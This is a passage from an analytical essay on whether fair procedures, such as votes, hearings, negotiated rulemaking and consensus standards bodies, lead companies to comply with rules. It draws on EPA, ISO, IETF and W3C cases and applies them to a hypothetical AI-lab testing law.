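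Markussen and Tyran list about two dozen papers that found people cooperate more under rules or leaders they chose, and more than a dozen with mixed, null or negative results. They conclude that the evidence does not establish a regular benefit. Counting papers cannot show the average size of the effect, but the review suggests when to expect one. In one experiment the effect was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, apparently because one person's vote is better evidence of a small group's intentions. In another, voting raised contributions only when participants could also talk and make promises. When Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated Tyran and Feld's experiment in China, participants cooperated more if the experimenters imposed the rule.

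Groups can also vote down a rule that would have helped them. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, Dannenberg and Gallier's survey of experiments, finds that cooperation tends to be higher under rules that people choose. But many groups fail to adopt a rule and then often do badly, so the survey does not conclude that letting people choose works better than imposing rules from outside.

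All of this evidence concerns voting, which gives people much more power than a hearing does. The invented lab testified before a committee but had no vote on the testing law. It was more like the Swedish students who discussed what to do with their money before an expert decided, and who were hardly more willing to accept the decision. The voting experiments apply more directly to a pledge that labs adopt among themselves, or to a standards committee on which they have votes.

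### Evidence from regulated organisations

In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite tested whether perceived fairness affects how well organisations comply with rules. They asked the chief executives of Australian nursing homes how fair they found the government's inspection process, and measured the homes' compliance with legal standards using inspectors' ratings. This avoids the main weakness of Tyler's survey, because the executives did not rate their own compliance. Most of the aspects of fairness in the study had no reliable effect on compliance.

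The method is unlikely to explain that weak result. An executive whose home keeps failing inspections has a motive to call the inspectors unfair, which would create a link between perceived fairness and compliance even if perceived fairness changed nothing. Nursing homes should also be a favourable case for finding an effect, because they are fairly small and a chief executive's attitude can reach the people who wash and feed the residents. In a company with thousands of employees, the executive's opinion of a regulator has to pass through more people to affect daily work.

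In *Nurturing Regulatory Compliance* (2009), Kristina Murphy, Tyler and Amy Curtis used surveys about taxation, social security and law enforcement to show that fair treatment matters more to people who doubt the laws are legitimate than to people who accept them. This would help regulators dealing with a lab that thinks only Congress may regulate AI. The result need not contradict the finding that distrust weakens the effect of a fair procedure on losers, because someone can reject a tax law and still trust the official who applies it.

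However, these surveys covered individuals and relied on their own accounts of whether they complied. Taxpayers and benefit claimants also answer for their own conduct, as do many of the Danish farmers Winter and May studied, since a farmer's sense of duty can directly affect how the farm is run. This research gives some reason to expect fair treatment to influence a sole trader or a small developer, but much less reason to expect it to influence a large company's main decisions.

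The nursing-home study and much of the survey research are also about fair enforcement, which a good legislative procedure cannot guarantee. An inspector who ignores a lab's explanation of an odd test result could undo any goodwill the hearings created, while a considerate inspector might create goodwill even for a law that the legislature rushed through.

### Why a company is not one large person

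People in a lab see different parts of the process. Its lobbyists attended the hearings and know whether the committee listened. Its lawyers read the committee's replies and may have found them careful or noticed a technical mistake. The engineers who will run the tests probably attended no hearings, and their opinion of the procedure depends largely on what their managers tell them. If the chief executive ridicules the law at a staff meeting, the engineers may be no more motivated to follow it, even if the hearings were careful.

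Staff also judge how their own employer applies the rule. If the lab tells its testing team to work weekends for six weeks without asking the team how to arrange the work, the engineers may resent the law, even though the legislature had no part in that decision. Compliance officers may insist on thorough testing whether or not they think the hearings were fair, because their job is to enforce the law inside the company.

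People also leave, and their successors inherit rules they had no part in debating. *Inherited Institutions* reports an experiment in which one group of participants voted on a rule and a second group then lived under it. The vote raised cooperation in the first group but not in the second, where a vote to reject the rule may have slightly reduced it. AI companies hire quickly, so within a few years most of the staff bound by a testing law may know of the hearings only secondhand, if at all.

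Even executives who respect the procedure may not be free to act on that respect. A board can tell them that they owe it to shareholders not to give up $20 million just because a committee treated the company courteously. American corporate law generally doesn't allow directors to break the law deliberately for profit, so this argument can't justify ignoring a statute. It is stronger where the law is ambiguous or the rule is a voluntary code. If counsel says that a new model might count as an update and so escape testing, an executive who prefers to test anyway has to explain to the board why the company should accept a delay it could avoid, which is harder if rivals are releasing models without waiting.

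The voting experiments leave out this step, in which an individual's attitude shapes an organisation's decision. The students played for small sums of their own and answered to nobody, whereas an executive who cooperates out of respect for a decision is spending other people's money.

### Where individual attitudes can still matter

A few people at the top of a lab decide whether to release a model untested. The decision is visible to the state, involves a lot of money and goes through lawyers. An engineer's view of the hearings is unlikely to affect it, and a chief executive's view will matter mainly where the executive controls the company or the financial arguments are evenly balanced. A regulator who wants labs to wait the full six weeks should therefore rely more on penalties and clear definitions than on goodwill.

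The testing done during those six weeks is different, because two engineers can run the same required test and learn very different things from it. One runs the standard questions, records that the model refused to help with a dangerous request, and stops there. The other notices that the model hesitated before refusing, rewords the request and finds that the model now complies. No statute can specify every such follow-up, and a supervisor may never know that an engineer skipped one. As with the littering and speeding in Tyler's survey, an individual makes these choices alone and is unlikely to be caught. If perceived fairness affects conduct anywhere in a lab, it probably affects these choices, although nobody has tested this with AI staff.

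The report to the state also leaves room for discretion, but less. The person drafting it can describe a failure in the first paragraph or in an appendix, and can call it "a successful attack" or "an edge case". Lawyers and managers will edit the draft, and they may overrule a candid author. Someone who thinks the law deserves respect has more influence over the raw notes than over the version that reaches the regulator.

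Reporting a breach is the decision that depends most on individual attitudes, because it takes only one person. Suppose 20 employees know that their lab relabelled a new model to avoid testing, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If a fairer procedure raised each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 1 − 0.90²⁰, or about 88 percent. In reality, employees influence one another, and fear of dismissal may matter far more than their opinion of the legislature, so a regulator would also have to protect those who report. Still, a fair procedure could affect compliance without persuading anyone in charge, because executives who think the law is foolish may obey it if they expect someone on their staff to report them.

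## Negotiating a regulation with those it will bind

Negotiated rulemaking is a procedure that US federal agencies occasionally use. It gives companies more influence over a regulation than testifying at a hearing, where they have no control over the text, but less than the students had when they voted on a fine. Before proposing a regulation, the agency forms a committee of its own staff and representatives of the companies, campaign groups and others the rule would affect, and they try to agree on a text. Any one member can usually block an agreement, but the committee cannot make the agency adopt the text it agrees on.

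The method grew out of dissatisfaction with notice and comment, the ordinary procedure in which an agency publishes a proposal, receives written comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* recounts that in 1982 Philip Harter, an administrative law specialist, blamed a "malaise" in federal rulemaking on how defensively agencies and companies dealt with each other. Harter proposed that they bargain face to face. Several agencies tried it in the 1980s, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

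### From invitation to final rule

Suppose Congress passed a testing law like the invented state's and left a federal agency to define a "new model" and decide who may evaluate one. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) describes what the Negotiated Rulemaking Act would require if the agency chose to negotiate these details.

The agency would first decide whether negotiation is in the public interest. It can ask a neutral convenor to identify the affected parties and judge whether talks could succeed. It would then publish a notice that gives the interests the rule would significantly affect, the people the agency proposes to represent them, and a timetable. Anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat on the negotiating committee if they think nobody on the list represents them. The Act suggests a limit of 25 members and requires at least one to represent the agency.

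The committee meets in public, usually with an impartial facilitator, and sets its own ground rules. Under the Act, consensus means unanimity unless the members unanimously choose a looser standard. Smaller groups do much of the bargaining, often in private. The lab might accept a broad definition of "new model" if evaluators have to protect its trade secrets, and a campaign group might accept that secrecy if the agency publishes a summary of every result.

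If the committee agrees, the agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal. The public can still comment, the agency can change the text before issuing the final rule, and opponents can sue. Courts give a negotiated rule no more deference than any other. If the talks fail, the committee can report the points on which its members agreed, and the agency writes the rule itself.

### What each side promises

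Before starting, the agency has to consider whether it will, as far as its legal duties allow, base its proposal on the committee's consensus. The members must be willing to negotiate in good faith. They sometimes promise not to sue if the final rule matches the agreement, but the Act does not require this.

The agency's promise to follow the negotiated consensus may be unenforceable. In a case that Schuck and Kochevar discuss, an Education Department official had told companies servicing student loans that the department would follow the consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the companies could not enforce this. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that public comments would be pointless if the agency had already bound itself, and thought the promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". Schuck and Kochevar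 consider such fears exaggerated, because negotiated rules still go through public comment and court review. But because of those safeguards, the lab may give up its objection to a broad definition in return for secrecy, and then see the agency keep the definition and drop the secrecy. The lab would then have a stronger grievance than a company that had only testified.

A member can also join a consensus while still disliking the rule. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, compare this to a judge who joins a compromise opinion despite disagreeing with parts of it. If a lab consents in this way and then complies, its consent could explain why, but so could any concessions it may have won through its power to block an agreement.

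### Time and lawsuits

Congress hoped that negotiation would produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Coglianese tested whether it did in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, out of more than 47,000 final rules issued since 1983. Twelve of the 35 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Coglianese compared these with the agency's other rules. The negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, while a group of substantial EPA rules from the late 1980s took 3.0 years.

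Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, or 50 percent, compared with 26 percent of all EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991 and 35 percent of significant air pollution and hazardous waste rules issued between 1980 and 1991. Supporters of negotiation had believed about 80 percent of the agency's rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by a former head of the EPA and found no analysis behind it.

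Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted a negotiation that the EPA abandoned. He calculated that negotiation cut the time by about a third, as Freeman and Langbein report. The abandoned negotiation seems to be one over protecting farmworkers from pesticides, where the rule took almost seven years. Without that case, the average in Coglianese's data falls to 2.4 years, a cut of about a fifth, so it explains roughly half of the disagreement. But an agency cannot know in advance whether talks will break down, so an estimate of how long negotiation takes should include the failures.

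Harter also argued that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed. This is partly right, since several suits concerned provisions that the EPA had added later. Those suits are evidence that the agency departed from agreements, not that the agreements failed. But three chemical trade associations that had no seat in a negotiation over wood furniture coatings sued over a list of chemicals "of potential concern" that the committee had agreed to.

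Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 35 percent chance of a challenge, six or more would be challenged about a fifth of the time by luck. Agencies may also choose to negotiate rules that people would fight over anyway, as Schuck and Kochevar point out, though Coglianese found no sign that the EPA had picked unusually slow ones. Still, the data are hard to reconcile with the belief that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits.

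Lawsuits are also a poor measure of acceptance, since a company may sue, lose and then follow the rule, or evade it without ever suing.

### What the negotiators thought

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein asked the participants themselves. In the first phase of their study, they telephoned about 100 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations, including company representatives, environmentalists, state officials and the agency's own staff. In the second, they put the same questions to 51 people involved in six conventional EPA rules that were roughly similar in subject, complexity and impact. Participants rated each rule and how it was made on a scale from −5, meaning it could not be worse, to +5, meaning it could not be better. These are some of the averages that Freeman and Langbein reproduce:

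| | Conventional | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulemaking process overall** | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| **Benefits to own organisation** | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| **Economic efficiency of the rule** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Quality of the scientific analysis** | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Own ability to comply** | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| **Others' ability to comply** | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Negotiators also reported learning more. When asked what they had learned, participants in conventional rulemaking answered "nothing" about a fifth of the time, and no negotiator did. Negotiators most often said they had learned what the other parties wanted and why. That could help a legislature or agency dealing with labs, since a lab may not know why a campaign group insists on outside evaluators, and the group may not know which part of a test takes six weeks.

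Negotiation affected the timing of participants' influence more than the amount. Two-thirds of negotiators thought they had made a major or moderate contribution to the proposed rule, compared with a third of participants in conventional rulemaking. But the conventional participants were more likely to think they had changed the rule between the proposal and the final version. Kerwin and Langbein found no significant difference between the groups when they combined the two stages, though fewer than 50 people had answered both questions. Similar shares of negotiators (48 percent) and conventional participants (44 percent) thought some party had too much influence.

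Negotiators reported using 26 percent of their organisation's available resources, compared with 14 percent for participants in conventional rulemaking. Environmental groups reported using 50 percent and state agencies 12 percent, although differences between types of organisation were not statistically significant. Environmental groups also found it harder than businesses to decide whether to join, and small organisations told interviewers they feared that staying away would damage their interests. No environmentalist reported having all the information they needed.

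Freeman and Langbein reply that small groups were at a disadvantage in conventional rulemaking too, and that these groups disliked both methods about equally. This is a fair defence of negotiation relative to conventional rulemaking, but it would not reassure an AI safety group with four staff that must either send one of them to a year of meetings or let the labs' lawyers write the definitions without it.

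### How much credit the negotiating deserves

Negotiators may have been happier because they liked negotiating or because they got a better rule. Freeman and Langbein credit mostly the rule, but they argue that the procedure also helped. Using regression, they estimate that negotiators rated the process about 2.5 points higher than other participants who thought equally well of the rule's efficiency and its net benefit to their organisation, and who were alike in other measured ways.

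This estimate is larger than the 1.8-point gap it is meant to explain because the regression also adjusts for complexity, measured by how many issues and sides the participants mentioned. Negotiated rules scored 4.1 on this measure and conventional rules 2.5, and each extra point of complexity lowered ratings of the process by about 2 points. Complexity alone would therefore have put negotiated rules more than 3 points behind, and the regression adds that difference to the estimated effect of the procedure.

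Adjusting for complexity is reasonable if the EPA chose harder problems for negotiation. But people who spend months arguing will probably discover more issues and more sides, so the negotiation may have produced some of the complexity. In that case, the added complexity is a drawback of the procedure, and adjusting for it makes the procedure look too good.

A rough calculation that leaves out the adjustment uses only the two ratings of the rule. Negotiators rated the net benefit to their organisation 3.6 points higher and the rule's efficiency 2 points higher. Multiplying by the regression's estimates of what each point is worth gives:

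3.6 × 0.20 + 2.0 × 0.25 ≈ 1.2

A better opinion of the rule would then account for about two-thirds of the 1.8-point gap, leaving 0.6 points for everything else, including the negotiating. So the procedure's effect could be anywhere from about half a point to 2.5 points on an 11-point scale, and data on only 14 rules can't narrow that range much. Even the lower figure assumes that people judged the rule independently of the process, but those who enjoyed the talks may have rated the resulting text more favorably.

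Coglianese has suggested another explanation for participants' satisfaction, that people who work hard on something tend to persuade themselves it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein answer that it doesn't matter why participants are satisfied, as long as they are. But the reason could matter for compliance. If satisfaction comes from the effort of negotiating, the engineers who run a lab's tests won't share its chief negotiator's satisfaction.

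The study also did not single out people who still thought the rule was wrong. Its averages combine participants who got what they wanted with those who didn't, so they do not show whether negotiating helps people accept a rule they still disagree with.

The ratings also don't show that anyone complied. Freeman and Langbein state that nobody had yet compared compliance with negotiated and conventional rules. They suggested counting violations and penalties under each, comparing companies that took part in the negotiations with companies that did not, and randomly assigning rules to one procedure or the other. The closest evidence in the ratings is that negotiators had more confidence in other people's ability to comply. That confidence could make a lab readier to run tests if it fears that its rivals will skip them, but the lab could still doubt that rivals who are able to comply will do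 so.

### An agreement that held and one that came apart

In 1991 a front-page *New York Times* article praised two environmental agreements as alternatives to lawsuits. Coglianese describes what happened to each afterwards.

One negotiation concerned haze over the Grand Canyon from a coal-fired power station in Arizona. The EPA had proposed that the station cut its sulphur emissions by 70 percent, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90 percent cut averaged over three hours. The EPA then let the two sides look for something better, and after two months they agreed on a 90 percent cut averaged over a year. The environmentalists got the deeper cut, and the longer averaging period presumably gave the owners more room to make up for days of high emissions. The participants had reportedly promised not to sue if the rule reflected their compromise,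 and none did. Irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity sued the EPA, but the court upheld the rule. This was not strictly a negotiation under the 1990 Act, because it came after the EPA had published a proposal.

The other agreement was a formal negotiated rulemaking on cleaner petrol. In August 1991, car makers, oil companies, producers of renewable fuels and environmentalists reached what one report called a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". The EPA published the final rule two and a half years later. Within ten days, the oil industry's main trade association and Texaco sued because the rule let the EPA publish refiner-specific data that they considered confidential. Two other oil companies challenged provisions that affected them, although other refiners and the trade association had in theory represented them in the talks. An association of about 200 tanker-truck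 companies, which had no representative in the talks, sued because the rule made its members liable for substandard fuel they carried for others.

The trade association also accused the EPA of breaking the agreement by keeping a second stage of limits on nitrogen oxides. The EPA answered that the committee had negotiated only the first stage. Drivers complained of higher prices and of headaches they blamed on an additive. Venezuela and Brazil, whose refiners faced different requirements, won a case against the rule at the World Trade Organization.

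The Grand Canyon talks were easier because they concerned one power station, and each side could trade something it cared about less for something it cared about more. The EPA had also shown what it would do if the talks failed, and neither side liked it. In the petrol talks, the committee left important questions for later and did not represent everyone who would have to obey or pay. Most of the trouble came from those gaps, so the case is weak evidence of whether companies keep agreements they actually made.

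The negotiation over farmworkers failed earlier, when one of the parties walked out. The EPA wrote the rule without full consensus. Congress later delayed parts of it, and both farmers and farmworkers criticized it. Coglianese's explanation is that negotiation cannot resolve every conflict over values or scientific evidence. By contrast, Coglianese found no lawsuits over the negotiated rules on wood-burning stoves and coke ovens.

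### Whether an AI safety rule is a good candidate

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, began recommending negotiated rulemaking in 1982. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017) treats it as one option among several. It advises agencies to consider negotiating when the rule significantly affects a limited number of identifiable interests, a balanced committee is likely to negotiate in good faith, and the agency has enough time and money. The agency should also be prepared to use the result.

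The condition about numbers concerns the interests affected, so a rule for frontier labs may not meet it even though the rule might cover only five or six companies. A testing rule would also affect evaluators, hospitals that buy models, academic researchers and open-weight developers. Most of these groups could send a representative, but it is hard to see who could make concessions for thousands of open-weight developers. The oil companies sued even though their trade association had a seat in the negotiations, so a loose community of programmers is unlikely to feel bound by a representative it did not choose.

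Delay is a more serious problem. The 35 negotiated rules in Coglianese's study took an average of 835 days. A committee might agree on six weeks of testing because evaluators need that long, then find when the rule is published that new tools have cut the work to six days or that new models need twelve weeks. The committee could instead negotiate how the agency will revise the testing period. ACUS recommends that agencies consider standing committees, from which they can form a negotiating group when they need one, and Freeman and Langbein suggest calling negotiators back while the agency puts a rule into effect. But every revision could reopen the whole agreement. A lab that accepted a broad definition in exchange for six weeks of testing will want something in return for agreeing to twelve.

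Deeply held values are harder to bargain over than deadlines. Freeman and Langbein note that most commentators think issues involving such values are unsuitable for negotiation. A researcher who believes that six weeks of testing will let a lethal model through can't easily accept that risk in exchange for a better reporting form. An agency can reduce the problem by following ACUS's advice to state at the outset what it will not negotiate. It could declare that labs must have outside tests and leave the committee to decide how evaluators handle trade secrets or what happens when no qualified evaluator is free. That would suit a lab whose real objection is to delay or leaks. A lab that objects to outside testing itself would gain little and might do better to stay out of the negotiation and sue.

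The people with the most to lose from a bad AI rule would mostly be absent from the negotiation. In the first phase of Kerwin and Langbein's study, 65 percent of participants thought everyone who should have been involved was there, but the interviewers could not ask those who were missing. Freeman and Langbein acknowledge that no one on the committees represented ordinary consumers, unless one counts the agency. They recommend more money and technical help for poorer groups, and an expert to speak for scattered interests. An AI committee would need both, because labs and hospitals could easily be satisfied with a test that protects neither patients nor bystanders.

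The labs' power to block agreement would make this worse if they preferred no rule. An agency could weaken that power by first publishing a strict draft and announcing that it will adopt the draft if talks fail, much as the EPA's proposal for the Grand Canyon gave both sides a reason to bargain. The labs might then sign a workable rule and keep to it, though some of their cooperation would come from fear of the draft.

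If the agency mainly needs technical information, it does not need consensus. ACUS suggests gathering such information through public comment, individual meetings or group discussions. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI also relied on consultation, while independent experts wrote the text. Negotiation seems most useful for the narrower provisions that labs could otherwise exploit. A lab that helped write the definition of a new model will find it harder to claim later that it misunderstood the definition, and the rivals who negotiated with it will know what it agreed to.

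## Consensus and appeals in technical standards bodies

Companies that lose an argument over a technical standard often build products that meet it anyway, although nobody fines them for refusing. Standards cover things like how browsers display pages, how programs store documents and, increasingly, how companies should test and document AI systems. The committees that write standards seek agreement among the people who will use them, as in negotiated rulemaking, but one member usually can't block a standard.

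### When an objection counts

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, not companies. A company takes part when a national body appoints the company's experts to the working groups that write drafts. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important affected group. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity.

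The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is "sustained". To qualify, objectors must have stated their opposition at minuted meetings and maintained it, and they must represent an important part of an affected interest. Otherwise, the leaders record the objection and proceed. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they don't have to succeed, and the objectors have no veto. When the leaders are unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members can be enough to move it forward.

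The national bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. Negative votes count only if they come with technical comments, so a country that wants to stop a standard has to explain what is wrong with it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, decides by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. It has no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Resnick (2014) describes the process in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), written mainly for the people who chair IETF groups. A chair can declare rough consensus once the group has properly considered each objection and either changed the proposal or given a good reason for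 leaving it alone, even if the objector is not satisfied. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an option, which helps them decide where to start the discussion without suggesting that they are counting votes.

Suppose a group working this way is writing a standard for evaluators who test new AI models. Under the draft, they would put each dangerous request to a model once. One engineer points out that a model's answers vary, so a model that complies one time in 20 would pass a single trial 95 percent of the time. A hundred people write that the draft is ready, but none of them answers the engineer, so the chair cannot declare consensus. The group then raises the number of trials to 60, which would catch such a model about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and the engineer withdraws the objection.

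Later, a lab's engineer asks the group to adopt the lab's own file format for test results. The other five active members reply that an existing format works well enough and evaluators already have software for it. The engineer is not persuaded and gets a hundred colleagues, mostly from sales, to write in support of the lab's format. The chair asks them for any information the group has not considered, and nobody replies. The chair can now declare rough consensus for the existing format, with five people for it and more than a hundred against. Resnick gives similar examples, about a protocol that would congest the network and an algorithm that suits one company's hardware, but admits that an appeals body would find the second kind of case extremely hard to sort out.

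Resnick also rejects the bargaining that negotiated rulemaking depends on. If two engineers each drop a real objection in return for the other's silence, the standard ends up with two unresolved faults. If an objector gives up from exhaustion, the group still has to deal with the objection. IETF groups don't always work this way, and Resnick wrote the document partly because many of their decisions had become hard to tell apart from votes. One reader, in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), objected that an earlier draft changed the IETF's practice instead of clarifying it, because older guidance let the group's dominant view prevail.

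Rough consensus gives dissenters an answer to their objection, which a hearing may not. But it also gives the chair a lot of power. If the chair in the example worked for a rival lab, the engineer who wanted a different file format might reasonably doubt that the group had answered the objection.

### Who can appeal

An IETF participant who thinks the chair made a wrong decision can appeal, and Resnick holds that a technical error is always a valid ground. The appeal can go to the managers responsible for that area of work, then to the IETF's steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

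In ISO and IEC, only national bodies can appeal, so a lab would first have to persuade its country's standards body to do so within the eight-week limit. A participating member can argue that a committee broke the rules, or that its action is bad for international trade, safety, health or the environment. If the appeal concerns a draft standard, it must also raise a question of principle or show that the contents could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. The technical management board hears appeals against a technical committee, and a council board makes the final decision. Work on the standard continues during an appeal, up to and including the approval vote, so the losing side can't use an appeal to stall it. However, companies may already be building products to the text by the time an appeal succeeds.

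### Why losers use the standard anyway

The lab that wanted its own file format will probably adopt the standard one. Suppose its own format would save it $2 million a year, but hospitals that spend $30 million a year with the lab can read only the standard format. The lab would adopt the standard even if it thought the chair was biased. The hospitals' money is enough to explain the decision, though some engineers also respect the process and some want to keep a good reputation for the next argument.

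In standards bodies, it is easy to check whether the losing side still disagreed, which is one of the three conditions for attributing its compliance to the procedure. Votes against and technical comments leave a record that lobbying over a bill often doesn't. It is much harder to show that the losing side could have refused the standard without serious loss, because refusing can mean selling products that don't work with anyone else's.

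The remaining condition is that the loser would probably have rejected the same text if it had come from a different process. The history of software suggests that the loser would have accepted it anyway. The developers of OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, put a lot of work into reading and writing Microsoft's .doc format, which no standards committee had approved, because their users had so many .doc files.

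### Office Open XML

Microsoft's next format, Office Open XML, which is used for .docx files, did go through a standards body, and it caused one of the most bitter disputes in ISO's history. Ecma International, an industry standards group, approved it in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure for existing standards. Opponents, including IBM, said that its roughly 6,000 pages were too many to review in the time allowed, that it was too closely tied to Microsoft's older products, and that it was unnecessary because ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument.

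The first ballot, in September 2007, failed. Only 53 percent of the participating members' votes were in favour, and 26 percent of all votes were against, just over the limit of a quarter. The national bodies sent in about 3,500 comments, or roughly 1,000 without duplicates, and Ecma wrote a response to each. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to review the responses. Eight hours of discussion a day would have allowed less than two and a half minutes for each one. The delegates discussed only a minority individually and dealt with most of the rest in a single written ballot, in which many delegations abstained or took no position.

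National bodies then had until the end of March to change their votes. Enough did so for the standard to pass, with 75 percent of participating members in favour and 14 percent of all votes against.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa argued that the Geneva meeting had not followed the rules and had left countries with too little information for the final vote. Brazil complained, among other things, that national bodies had not received the revised text on time. In August 2008 ISO and IEC announced that the appeals had too little support on their technical boards to proceed, and they published the standard that November.

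The procedure worked well in some respects. The failed first ballot forced Ecma to respond to every criticism and revise the text, and the final vote cleared both thresholds comfortably. But a fast track was a poor choice for a disputed text of 6,000 pages. For most of the objections, the delegates never discussed whether Ecma's reply was any good. The appeals then failed without the full hearing that might have settled the question.

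Some of the national votes were also questionable. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing help if they joined the national committee and supported the format. Microsoft called this a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote, officially because one member had voted more than once. Norway's standards body voted yes although most of its technical committee opposed approval. Recruiting allies makes sense when votes decide the outcome, which is one reason Resnick wants chairs to count unanswered objections instead.

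Thirteen of the 23 members of the Norwegian committee later resigned. Public IT bodies from six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela, said they would no longer assume an ISO standard was suitable for government use. The dispute damaged ISO's legitimacy with several governments, but it did not stop a competitor from supporting the format. OpenOffice's developers, whose own format was its rival, released a version in October 2008 that could open .docx files. Microsoft was slow to comply in full. Office 2010 could not save files in the strict version of the standard, and Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, publicly criticised the company for this.

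### Encrypted Media Extensions

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, writes many of the standards for web pages. In 2012 engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let a web page play copy-protected video by passing it to separate decryption software in the browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected mainly because of a US law that forbids bypassing copy protection, even for many otherwise lawful purposes. A researcher who looked for security holes in the decryption software might be sued.

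The EFF had joined the W3C to fight the proposal from inside, and it suggested a compromise. Members could have their standard if they promised not to use such laws against people who bypassed EME for legitimate reasons, such as security research or adapting videos for disabled viewers. The W3C already asked members for a similar promise about patents. Members did not agree on the compromise, and in July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the objections and approved EME.

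The EFF appealed, which no member had done before. Under the W3C's rules, an appeal went to a vote of all members if 5 percent of them supported it. In the vote, 108 members backed the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

This appeal was more serious than the one over Office Open XML, because it led to a vote that could have overturned the decision. The W3C had also given reasons for rejecting the objections. Berners-Lee had argued that copy-protected video would exist with or without a standard, and that EME was safer for users than the alternatives. The EFF thought this did not answer its point about lawsuits, and accused the W3C of abandoning consensus. The vote gives that complaint some support. Leaving out abstentions, 65.5 percent voted in favour and 34.5 percent against, so the standard would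 have narrowly missed ISO's two-thirds threshold and clearly exceeded its limit on opposition. The comparison is loose, since countries vote at ISO and organisations vote at the W3C. Another weakness was that a single person ruled on the objections. Since 2023, a council of mostly elected members has ruled on such objections.

After resigning, the EFF continued the lawsuit it had started in 2016 against the US law itself, but an appeals court rejected its broad challenge in 2024. The EFF didn't make a browser, so its resignation is weak evidence about compliance. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is a better example. It disliked copy protection but announced in 2014 that it would support EME, because people who couldn't watch films in Firefox would switch to another browser. Firefox added EME in 2015, two years before the W3C approved it, so the approval procedure cannot be why Mozilla accepted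 it.

### European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in education or the courts, and relies on standards for the technical detail. For general-purpose models, a code of practice provides that detail instead. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has been working since 2021.

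Once the European Commission has checked a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the matching legal requirements. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said this legal certainty is what companies want from such standards. A lab can try to show compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself, so a lab that lost an argument in JTC 21 still has a good reason to follow the standard.

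Hallensleben (2025), who chairs JTC 21, writes in *Generative AI and international standardization* that standards get their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake, though with limits in practice. It is hard to establish how well JTC 21 includes everyone. A 2025 survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group found that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. But Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission has no official figures, and the list of members doesn't give their employers. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because an "independent" consultant may have clients in the industry, and a large company can afford to send people to every meeting.

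Four organisations that receive EU money represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Some have real influence, such as the small-business group, which leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. The environmental group mostly follows the work. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost of long projects. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, but they don't vote or draft. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit themselves. They say the Commission should take charge on politically contested subjects.

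The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts that February, it found problems with their structure, their scope and how detailed their requirements were. It also decided that JTC 21 could not rely on an existing international standard for managing AI, because that standard treated risk differently from the Act. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the delay was due to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The presentation projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, although the high-risk rules were due to apply that August.

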